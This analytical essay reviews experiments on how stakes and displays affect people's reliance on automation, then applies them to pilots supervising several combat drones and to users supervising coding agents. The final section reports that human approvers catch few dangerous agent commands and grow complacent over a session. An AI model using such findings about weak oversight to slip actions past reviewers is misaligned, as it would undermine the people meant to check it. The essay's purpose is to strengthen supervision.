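A person can rate the danger of a situation high and the danger of relying on the machine low, or the reverse, because they judge the two from different facts. An operator supervising the harbour ferry during a crowded regatta will see a lot of danger in the crossing, but may see little in letting the ferry steer if they have watched it handle 50 regattas without trouble. On the ferry's first day of service, in an empty harbour, the same operator might think the crossing safe but be wary of a machine they have never seen at work.

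The two risks can also rise together. Fog makes any crossing more dangerous because nobody can see the kayaks, and an operator who knows that the ferry depends on its cameras will also see more risk in relying on it.

Stuck and colleagues conclude from limited research that perceived situational risk affects what people do with a machine, while perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. This makes sense, since a regatta may be a reason to steer a ferry by hand without being a reason to think worse of the ferry. However, the strong relationship with trust is less informative than it sounds, because saying that a machine is dangerous to depend on is close to saying that you don't trust it. The questionnaires for relational risk and trust may therefore partly measure the same thing.

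Their model also includes a person's general willingness to take risks, because two operators who see the same danger may act differently. An experimenter who raises the stakes changes only the situational risk, so participants may rely on the machine less without trusting it less.

### Paying to check

In 2021, Loft and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with a version of the vehicle task. Choosing the wrong vehicle cost participants more of their bonus on high-risk missions than on low-risk ones. They could pay to check the advice with a calculator. Some participants had a basic display and others had a more transparent one.

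On high-risk missions, participants used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also reported a heavier workload, but Loft and colleagues do not consider this a problem because participants caught more errors.

This is roughly how a sensible person would respond. Suppose the aid is wrong a quarter of the time, and the calculator, which always gives the right answer, costs 10 cents to use. If a mistake costs 20 cents, checking saves 5 cents on average and isn't worth the price, but if a mistake costs a dollar, checking saves 25 cents on average and is well worth it.

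Participants had no reason to become generally more suspicious of the machine when the stakes were higher, because a high-risk mission increased the penalties for accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice equally. Their best response was to put more effort into finding the right answer, and their extra use of the calculator suggests that they did.

Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less. Those with the basic display took longer over high-risk decisions than low-risk ones, but this difference disappeared with the transparent display. Participants' decisions were no more accurate with the transparent display, and their workload was about the same.

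### Is less checking a saving or a danger?

Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, because participants did just as well while spending less time and paying fewer calculator fees. They are right if the display let participants check the machine's arithmetic without the calculator, because an operator who can see how the machine added up a journey time gains little by adding it up again.

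The reduction in checking would be dangerous if the display reassured people only by making the advice look well founded. They could still do as well as before in an experiment where most of the advice was right. It is also unclear whether the airline pilots who did less to verify a more transparent machine's plans were reassured in this way.

People's overall accuracy can also stay the same while their mistakes become more harmful. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, and accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

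| | Basic display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 66 | 70 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 15 | 11 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 81 | 81 |
| Total harm | 109 | 145 |

In this invented example, the operator is equally accurate with both displays but causes a third more harm with the transparent one. The evidence doesn't suggest that this trade-off is typical. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments that used the vehicle task and found that more detail raised the hit rate but made no clear difference to the correct rejection rate.

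A more basic concern is that a transparent display mostly shows the machine's own working, whereas a calculator lets the operator check the machine's arithmetic independently. If the machine makes an arithmetic error but sets out its working neatly, an operator who has stopped doing sums may not notice.

Researchers could test which explanation is right by making the aid less reliable halfway through an experiment without telling participants. If the display had replaced the calculator, participants would catch the additional errors or start using the calculator again. If it had only reassured them, they would accept more wrong advice.

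### Letting people choose how much to see

Operators could also decide for themselves when to examine a mission more closely. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the two experiments in which participants could ask for the detailed display. They reasoned that people look for information when they expect it to be useful, so people who ask for detail should read it more carefully than those who get it automatically. They also expected people to ask for it more often when a mistake would have serious consequences.

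In the first experiment, they therefore marked each mission "Low" in blue or "High" in red. They told the students that choosing the wrong vehicle would reduce their bonus, particularly on high-risk missions. The students asked for the detail on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The stakes also had no clear effect on how often the students accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, or on how long they took.

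These results do not replicate what Loft and colleagues found with a similar task and the same method of setting stakes. If the missions were evenly divided between risk levels, each student received about 15 pieces of wrong advice at each level, or more than 1,000 per level across all students. That should be enough to detect a large effect, but it might not be enough to detect one of a few percentage points.

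One possible explanation is that the students didn't feel much was at stake. Their bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, an average of 20 cents each. Tatasciore and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because the same kind of incentive had worked in a study by Loft and colleagues.

The calculator may be a better explanation. It gave Loft and colleagues' participants a separate way to check advice, which they could use more when more was at stake. The students could only ask to see more of the machine's reasoning, which in this task has helped people accept good advice more than reject bad advice. Raising the stakes adds little to the value of a check that catches few extra errors. If the machine is wrong 20 percent of the time and seeing more of its reasoning raises the chance of catching an error by only two percentage points, looking saves less than half a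 cent on average, even when a mistake costs a dollar. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same experiment with and without a calculator.

Choosing the level of detail may also have increased workload. In the first experiment, the students rated their workload higher after the 50 missions in which they had this choice than after the 100 in which they didn't. The second experiment measured workload after every mission and found no such difference.

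People differed widely in how often they asked for the detail. In the first experiment, 12 students never asked and 4 asked every time. To help people decide when to look, Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing them how difficult each mission is likely to be for them, based on their own past results. They also describe an earlier study in which people requested detail on 68 percent of trials. Those people decided faster than others who had to step through all the detail in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Letting people choose may therefore save time, even if it doesn't help them catch errors.

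### Taking over the machine's work

Higher stakes can also lead people to do a machine's job themselves. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment from a project the US Air Force funded between 2015 and 2019. Thirty people each received $50 and then played a seven-minute air-defence simulation. If they scored too low, some would lose $10 and others would lose $40. Shaw chose $40 because earlier research suggested that people become averse to losses at about that amount.

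Each participant controlled four uncrewed aircraft and had to keep enemies out of a no-fly zone. A machine controlled four more and guarded a second no-fly zone. Participants could leave the machine to defend its zone alone or send their own aircraft to help.

People who could lose $40 intervened in the machine's zone more often than those who could lose $10. Fewer enemies reached the no-fly zone in the $40 group, but that group did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that operators may rely on a machine too little when the stakes are high, and give themselves unnecessary work.

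The scoring rules complicate this conclusion. Participants gained 50 points if the machine destroyed a "red" enemy in its own zone, but only 30 if they destroyed it there themselves. They lost 30 if it reached the no-fly zone. Let *q* be the chance that the machine would let the enemy through. Leaving the enemy to the machine was then worth, on average,

50 × (1 − *q*) − 30 × *q* = 50 − 80*q*.

If the participant was sure to hit the enemy and had nothing more urgent to do, intervening was worth 30 points and was the better choice only when *q* was above 0.25. Each outcome was worth half as many points for the other kind of enemy, "orange", so the threshold was the same.

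A participant who intervened whenever the machine had a one-in-ten chance of failing would therefore keep more enemies out but score fewer points. That is a mistake in the game, but it might be good judgement in real air defence, where stopping an enemy usually matters more than who stops it. Participants also had some reason to worry about the machine, because more enemies got through its zone than through their own.

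Shaw treats frequent intervention as a sign of low trust, although people with more to lose may just be making more effort. Economists face a similar problem with games in which one player decides how much money to send another. As Shaw notes, the amount may reflect the player's willingness to take risks instead of their trust in the other player.

Satterfield also varied the risk of working with a machine in the dissertation *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, and reports that people trusted the machine less after seeing it fail in training. The results on whether trust fell as risk rose were mixed. We would expect this if people calibrate their trust reasonably well, since a failure, unlike a larger penalty, is evidence about the machine.

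### False alarms and misses

The kind of errors people have experienced from a machine also affects how they rely on it. In Chancey and Handley's (2016) *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while also dealing with an alarm system. Half were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk one. Some had a system prone to false alarms, and others had one prone to missing real problems. Everyone used both a 90 percent reliable version and a 60 percent reliable one.

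People can depend on an alarm by responding when it sounds, which researchers call compliance, or by carrying on with other work while it is silent. The rate of false alarms affected how people responded to alarms but not what they did during silence, and the reverse was true for the rate of misses.

Chancey and Handley then used people's ratings to test whether trust explained these effects. Trust did explain the effect of false alarms, since the false-alarm rate affected trust and trust was related to how people responded. For misses, the evidence favoured the view that trust was not involved. Chancey had predicted this difference in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation on the same experiment. Chancey argues that trust guides behaviour only when a person faces an obvious choice and recognises a risk in it. An alarm makes the choice obvious, but people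 can easily overlook it when the system is silent.

The researchers also measured people's judgements of the system's performance, process and purpose separately. Judgements of its purpose helped explain how false alarms affected people's responses, but only in the high-risk group. Someone with little to lose may ignore a noisy alarm because it is a nuisance, without thinking about what its designers intended.

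This last finding is less certain than the others. There were only about 22 people for each combination of risk and error type. The researchers also measured trust but didn't manipulate it, so people who had begun to ignore an alarm may have lowered their trust ratings to match. If the results hold up, teaching operators why an alarm is worth trusting should improve their response when it sounds without changing how closely they watch when it is silent.

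### Does being vulnerable change trust?

These experiments varied the size of a loss. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues instead compared kinds of vulnerability. They screened 5,309 records, found 21 suitable studies of people's trust in robots, published between 2011 and 2020, and sorted them by how the robot might make a person vulnerable.

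Most of the studies compared trust in two versions of a robot or its behaviour. For example, one compared a robot fitness instructor with a tablet computer, and another compared a robot that made neutral comments with one whose comments expressed vulnerability. McKenna and colleagues measured each difference in trust as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

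Without four extreme results, the remaining 19 studies had an overall effect size (*g*) of 0.33. With an effect of that size, a random person from the group with the more trusted version would trust the robot more than a random person from the other group about 59 percent of the time.

| How the person was vulnerable | Studies | Average *g* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on a robot without knowing how competent it was | 7 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
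| Gave a robot sensitive information | 4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Risked money in a game | 5 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Worked close to a large, heavy robot | 3 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The first row shows that in studies where people were unsure of a robot's competence, the changes researchers made to the robot raised trust by about half a standard deviation. It doesn't show that people trust a robot more when they are unsure of its competence. The changes differed from study to study. If a new voice raised trust in one robot and a new way of moving barely affected trust in another, the difference might come from the voice, the movement or the participants rather than from how vulnerable anyone was.

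The differences between the rows could also be due to chance. The largest gap, between 0.49 and 0.13, is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.32. McKenna and colleagues' test of all four categories gave a *p* of 0.53, so differences at least this large would appear more than half the time if the categories had identical effects.

They rely more on another test, with a *p* below 0.001, and conclude that each kind of vulnerability has its own effect on trust. But that analysis tests only whether all four averages are zero. The result shows that changing a robot can affect trust in at least one category, and most of the evidence comes from the first row. None of the other three averages is clearly different from zero on its own.

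The four extreme results include the two largest negative effects, both from a study of a large robot, and the largest positive effect, from a study of uncertain competence. Removing all four made the averages more stable but also brought the top and bottom rows closer together.

The categories are uncertain. Two of the researchers sorted the studies independently and discussed any disagreements, which often arose because nearly every study involved some doubt about the robot's performance. In one study, a robot asked people to let it in or out of a dormitory. McKenna and colleagues discuss this study under sensitive information but count it under large robots. They acknowledge that independent raters who didn't know the purpose of the analysis would have sorted the studies more objectively.

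More importantly, McKenna and colleagues assigned a kind of vulnerability to each study without measuring how vulnerable its participants felt. Someone standing next to a heavy robot may feel safe if a researcher is holding an emergency stop button. To show that vulnerability changes trust, researchers would have to keep the robot the same, vary how badly its failure would affect participants, and ask them how vulnerable they feel and how much they trust the robot. McKenna and colleagues were planning a survey to find out how vulnerable people think participants are in such studies.

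### What the participants had to lose

Nearly all participants in this research risked points or small payments. Even the $40 in the air-defence game came out of money the researchers had just given them. A difference of a few dollars is not enough to predict what people would do if they might be injured.

Greater danger could make people check more carefully, or it could frighten them into a quick decision. It could also make them rely more on a machine, as it did with the Patriot operators, who believed they were under attack.

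Researchers have good reasons to avoid physical danger. McKenna and colleagues describe guidelines for experiments where a robot could hit someone. The guidelines call for a mechanism that stops the robot or a person who can take control of it. These precautions protect participants but remove much of the vulnerability that the experiment is meant to study. McKenna and colleagues also cite 2021 interviews in which robotics experts said researchers often play down the physical risks of robots.

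Experiments also make the stakes unusually obvious. The students in the vehicle task saw "High" in red before each high-risk decision, but a ferry operator has to notice that a routine crossing has become dangerous. People who respond well to a label may still miss the same risk without one.

Participants' choices also rarely affect anyone else. If they choose the wrong vehicle, they lose some of their own bonus, whereas an operator's mistake may injure a bystander. Some people may be more careful with a stranger's life than with their own money, and others may be less careful when they won't suffer the consequences. Researchers could safely study a mild version of this by making one participant's mistakes reduce another's payment.

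## How can one person judge the risk to a whole team when machines act on their own?

In most of the experiments described so far, one person dealt with one machine, but the US Air Force wants a fighter pilot to direct several Collaborative Combat Aircraft at once. These uncrewed jets fly with crewed fighters and work out for themselves how to carry out an order. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that two designs are in production and that the Air Force plans to have at least 500 aircraft by 2032. The Air Force has not made clear how many drones one pilot will control, but past proposals range from three to eight.

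Pilots have so far tried this on a much smaller scale. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new drones in flight for the first time, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The pilot gave general tactical orders to a single drone, and its software chose the manoeuvres.

### What a display for one machine leaves out

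A display that works well for one drone could fail with eight because the pilot can't check each display often enough. Suppose reading one drone's display takes five seconds, and the pilot can spare ten seconds a minute from flying. The pilot can check a single drone twice a minute, but with eight drones can check each one only every four minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 500 knots covers about 33 nautical miles.

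The drones also affect each other. A fighter and one drone form one pair of aircraft that could collide, while a fighter and eight drones form 36. One display might correctly show that a drone is turning left to avoid a radar, and another that a second drone is turning right to save fuel. Neither would show that the two turns lead to the same patch of sky. The pilot would have to combine the forecasts mentally, unless one display showed all the predicted paths.

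A mistake can also kill someone on the pilot's own side. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Greg Search, a test pilot and the first person in the Air Force to operate one of these drones, points out that a drone could save a fighter pilot by distracting an opponent, or collide with a friendly aircraft. The pilot who decides not to intervene may not be the one the drone hits, just as the crews who died in the Patriot shootdowns had no say in the decision to fire.

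### Behaviour that is unexpected but correct

In autumn 2025, Search was standing by to override a drone during flight tests. On its control software's first live flight in this type of aircraft, the drone had to hold an altitude and speed while working out which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. Search says this would be easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but the drone made an inappropriate turn. He ordered it onto a heading the team had chosen beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision.

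Pilots usually treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction. This makes sense for an autopilot that follows fixed rules, but the Air Force is paying for drones that can find solutions their operators didn't think of. In an example from Search, a drone is patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would fly along the new boundary, whereas the drone might cut the corner to cover more ground. That could be a clever choice or a mistake, and Search recommends that operators judge it on its merits.

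A pilot often has to decide whether to override a drone's surprising manoeuvre before finding out why the drone made it. As with any advice an operator can't check, the right choice depends on the stakes. If 80 of every 100 surprising manoeuvres are sound, the pilot should accept one only if an unsound manoeuvre would do less than four times as much harm as a needless override. Cutting a corner over empty desert may waste a little fuel, so the pilot can allow it. If the drone turns towards another aircraft, the pilot should override it at once, even though the turn is probably sound.

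By this reasoning, Search was right to step in during the test, because a clever turn would have gained the team very little and a bad one could have caused a collision. In combat, a surprising move might save the pilot's life, so overriding every one would do more harm.

To notice a surprise, the pilot also needs some idea of what the drone should be doing. A pilot who last looked at it four minutes ago may not have one, and so may not recognize a wrong turn. A pilot who supervises more drones could therefore notice fewer surprises even if the drones are no more predictable.

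Other people using the same airspace need predictability too. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports Pritchett's argument that machines acting independently are a poor fit for airspace where every aircraft's movements affect others. She says nobody clears an aircraft for take-off without limits on what it does next.

Letting drones improvise only within fixed limits could give both Pritchett and Search much of what they want. For example, a drone might choose its own search pattern but always keep a minimum distance from other aircraft. A pilot who saw it break that limit would know something was wrong without having to judge whether the manoeuvre was a good one.

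### Rating the risk before take-off

Search proposes a manual for supervising these machines, and the same manual would apply to every aircraft using the same control software. The manual would rate a task's risk by how hard the task is for the machine, how far the day's inputs differ from those in its training, and how much attention the operator can spare.

How hard a task is for a machine may differ greatly from how hard it is for a person. Search suggests that a drone trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of a different shape. Language models are similarly uneven. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* reports that, in tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes people 30 hours, but failed twice at a task that takes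 people ten seconds.

For the second, Search would run the software through many simulated tasks and map how reliable it is at each. Operators would then have to consider whether the simulation resembled the mission, since sensors may provide worse data in combat than in training.

The third depends on what the operator is doing. According to Search, one person could land only one drone with a joystick but could potentially manage hundreds patrolling fixed areas. A pilot chasing an enemy fighter at full speed might be able to give a command only once every five minutes, so a task that needed more frequent commands would get a higher risk rating.

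These three factors cover only part of the formula for when checking is worthwhile. The first two help estimate *p*, the chance that the machine is wrong, and the third affects *d*, the chance that the operator finds the error in time. None of them measures *L*, the harm from an uncorrected error. The expected harm that remains after the operator's checks is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, and leaving out *L* can put tasks in the wrong order:

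| Invented task | Chance of error | Chance the pilot catches it | Harm if not caught | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol over empty sea | 5% | 20% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Flying close to a fighter | 0.5% | 50% | 100 | 0.25 |

The patrol is harder for this drone and gets less of the pilot's attention, so it would get the worse rating under Search's scheme. But flying close to the fighter carries about six times the expected harm. The manual would need a fourth factor for who is nearby and what an error could do to them.

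Even a good manual leaves the pilot with decisions to make in flight. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said mental workload was already overwhelming operators. Trevithick quotes his warning about connecting everything to the drones: "I think we risk drowning people in the data". Cropsey wants the pilot to face a few simple, intuitive decisions, and compares the ideal system to a phone, which is very complex inside but easy to use.

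The comparison with a phone shows how difficult this will be. A phone is easy to use partly because its owner never has to judge whether its processor is working properly. Search calls for pilots to decide whether a drone's surprising behavior is a clever move or a malfunction, and they can't do that if the designers have hidden all the information that would help them.

One solution is to direct the pilot's attention to whichever drone most needs it. An experiment in office work suggests how much this can help. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft program for security analysts who review suspicious emails reported by colleagues. The program sorted the queue and explained its verdicts. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute as those who didn't, and their verdicts were more accurate.

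Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the program. An email queue is also a much easier setting than a formation of jets, because emails can wait and can't collide. A sorted display has the same weakness as one that adapts to the situation. If the software doesn't detect that a drone is in trouble, it will put it at the bottom of the list.

### The handler model

Search says that supervising the drone felt more like handling a dog than flying. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood develops this comparison into a proposal for training and responsibility. He argues that many advanced machines will never be transparent, but that soldiers already work well with partners whose minds they can't inspect. A dog handler trusts a dog because of long experience with it, and can often sense when it is likely to misbehave.

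Wood would therefore involve the operator, or handler, from the start. Handlers would watch the machine being trained, learn what data it was trained on, and try to trick it into making mistakes. On a mission, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to let it act. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Because handlers decide when to release the machine, they would be responsible for what it does, as a dog handler is for a dog.

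The proposal has a practical advantage over adding more to a display, because a pilot who learned in training that a drone cuts corners doesn't need to read an explanation when it does so in flight. Deliberately provoking failures should also help reduce complacency.

Wood offers no experiment showing that handlers judge machines better, and the comparison with pets partly undermines the case. Wood says owners may trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, but admits in a footnote that owners don't always predict their pets' behaviour as well as the psychologist. Trust that grows faster than the ability to predict is likely to lead to overtrust. A handler's gut feeling would be valuable only if it distinguished good behaviour from bad. Researchers could measure this with the same hit rates and correct rejection rates they use for displays.

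The most serious difficulty is that a software update can change how a drone behaves from one mission to the next, whereas a dog doesn't change so abruptly. After an update, months of experience with the drone may no longer apply. Search notes that even a drone with ten thousand years of perfect training data would make errors if its latest update contained a bug.

A single bug can also affect the whole fleet, because all the Air Force's drones of this kind share the core of their control software. Suppose each of eight drones has a 1 percent chance of making a serious navigation error on a mission. If the errors are independent, the pilot will see at least one on about 1 mission in 13, but two or more on only about 1 in 370. If a shared bug causes all the errors, all eight drones will make one at the same time on 1 mission in 100, and none will on the other 99.

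The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the pilot whose drones share the bug has far fewer chances to learn about it and faces a much worse emergency when it appears. A handler with eight dogs would rarely have this problem, because dogs don't all make the same mistake at once.

Wood acknowledges that faults can spread through connected machines and concludes that these machines need closer ties to their handlers than dogs do. Closer ties would help a handler stop a drone, but not predict what it will do after an update. The Air Force could deal with more of the problem by treating each major update as a new machine. Handlers would try to trick the updated software in a simulator before flying with it, and the Air Force would install it on a few aircraft first. Keeping two versions in the same formation might prevent all the drones from failing together, but the pilot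 would have to remember how each version behaves.

Software updates also complicate Wood's account of responsibility. It seems fair to blame a handler for releasing a drone in conditions that had confused it in training, but much less fair if engineers changed its software the night before without explaining the changes.

Familiarity can create a risk to people as well. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. The military buys such robots partly so that soldiers don't have to take risks like that. Wood suggests training handlers with a program that can then be installed in different vehicles, so that losing a vehicle doesn't feel like losing a partner.

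### Trust that is good enough

Much research on robots is about how to repair a person's trust after a robot makes a mistake. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the task, which they call trust satisficing. Their examples are mostly of search and rescue robots, but the idea also applies to drones.

Webb and Hunt distinguish the trust a person has in a machine from the trust a task requires, and both can change during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building requires little trust, whereas a drone flying near civilians requires a lot. If the person trusts the machine too little, an explanation from the machine of what it did, for example, may raise that trust. If the person trusts it too much, a warning about its limits can reduce that trust. The team can also reduce the trust the task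 requires by giving a person more control.

The last option is particularly useful because it works even when the team shouldn't trust the machine more. When Search ordered the drone onto a heading the team had already chosen, he gave it a simpler task that required less trust, so he didn't have to decide whether to trust its next turn.

The framework would also monitor trust during a mission. In a 2024 experiment, Webb, Hunt and colleagues had 22 people each work with two ground robots in a test area of about 200 square metres, and interrupted communications in one condition. Changes in people's trust were correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant complained that the robot had failed to come and help, and said they would have died if the gas leak had been real.

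Matching movements might be an early sign that trust is slipping, but it would be hard to use with aircraft, whose spacing depends on tactics. Webb and Hunt also suggest tracking how often people delegate tasks to a machine and how often they override it. But these measure reliance rather than trust, since a pilot overwhelmed by an attack might delegate everything and override nothing. The software could wrongly record this as great confidence. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that their trust measures need more evidence.

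Nobody can say how much trust is enough without first measuring the risk. Suppose commanders accept an average loss of 0.01 units per mission from each drone's errors. If an error on patrol causes a loss of 1 unit, they can accept a drone that errs on one mission in 100. If an error near a fighter causes a loss of 1,000 units, they can accept an error on only one mission in 100,000. A pilot's rating of 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire doesn't show which standard the drone meets.

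Once commanders have estimates of the risk, they can use them to decide how much freedom to give the drone, without measuring trust. Trust would still matter, because a pilot who distrusts a drone may override it even when it meets the standard.

A rating scale for test pilots could help define "good enough". Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes the scale, which records whether a pilot had to intervene, whether the flight could continue, and whether people or the aircraft were in danger. It also separates interventions that followed an existing procedure from those the pilot had to improvise. Search's override would count as the first, milder kind if the planned heading was part of a procedure. Commanders might require a drone to complete a certain number of flights without improvised interventions before they allow it near other aircraft. But the scale depends on pilots noticing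 problems, so a mistake that everyone missed would not lower a drone's rating.

Giving people more control also takes more of their attention, and they may have the least to spare when it is most needed. If an enemy jams the radio links, all eight drones may become less reliable together, and a pilot can't take over all of them at once. At least some would need a safe action they could carry out on their own, such as returning to base. Ordinary uncrewed aircraft already follow fixed instructions of this kind when they lose contact with their pilots.

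### How people supervise software that works on its own

Many people now supervise programs that write and run code, but few have supervised a group of combat drones. The coding programs can carry out long tasks and do serious damage, such as deleting a company's data. Their makers record how often people inspect, approve and interrupt the work, which gives a much larger sample of how people supervise machines than any flight test.

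Claude Code can prompt users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it.

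Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which closely matches research on complacency. Reading requests also catches few dangerous commands for the time it takes. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and each request took five seconds to read, someone who caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones would spend about ten hours reading for each one they caught.

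Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people are poor at the job. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little at stake. Still, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. A similar check could stop a drone from coming too close to another aircraft, but its software, and preferably its sensors, should be separate from the drone's, or it may miss the same things the drone missed.

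People are much more critical when they approve a plan. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of these users may have changed their minds rather than found an error in the plan. But people see plans less often than commands, and they can compare a plan with their own goals.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's early 2026 analysis of how people used Claude Code. New users let the program work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used it about 750 times. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of steps, compared with about 5 percent for new users.

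The research on complacency would lead us to expect experienced users to stop approving each action, but not to interrupt more often. The handler model fits both changes, since a good handler gives a familiar partner more freedom and knows when to step in. However, the figures don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments. Users who stop approving each action have to interrupt to change anything, and people who found the program frustrating may have quit long before their 750th session.

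People sometimes supervise a machine less closely when the work is harder. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that people had some oversight of 87 percent of the program's actions on simple tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. If errors on complex tasks are more likely and more harmful, then by the checking formula those tasks should get more oversight than simple ones. They may get less because they involve more steps than anyone wants to review.

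Data from public software projects are more encouraging about users, who did not accept everything the machine did. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of about 18,000 real sessions up to September 2026, people corrected Claude Code, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of the exchanges analysed.

They may be catching mainly the errors that are easy to see. Users notice when a program crashes, but a security weakness can go unnoticed for years. In the same collection, code changes written almost entirely by the machine introduced 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per 1,000 lines as those written by people alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the pattern resembles that of the vehicle and convoy experiments, in which people tended to miss the errors that took more work to find.

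Professional expertise doesn't remove the influence of a recommendation either. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis that involved choices with more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned which option the program would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. If there were two options and the program had no influence, the figure would be about 50 percent.

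Following the program wasn't necessarily a mistake, because both options were reasonable. But if hundreds of analysts use the same program, it could push all of them towards the same choice. The pilots of a drone fleet could have a similar problem, each believing they had decided independently.

The difference between plans and individual commands may be the most useful finding for these pilots. A pilot asked to approve every turn by eight drones would probably soon approve them all, but might think harder about an occasional question, such as whether two drones may leave the patrol to follow a target. A pilot in combat, though, can't stop and think before answering, as programmers usually can. The Air Force could compare the two kinds of request in a simulator by planting the same dangerous manoeuvre in each and counting how many pilots reject it.
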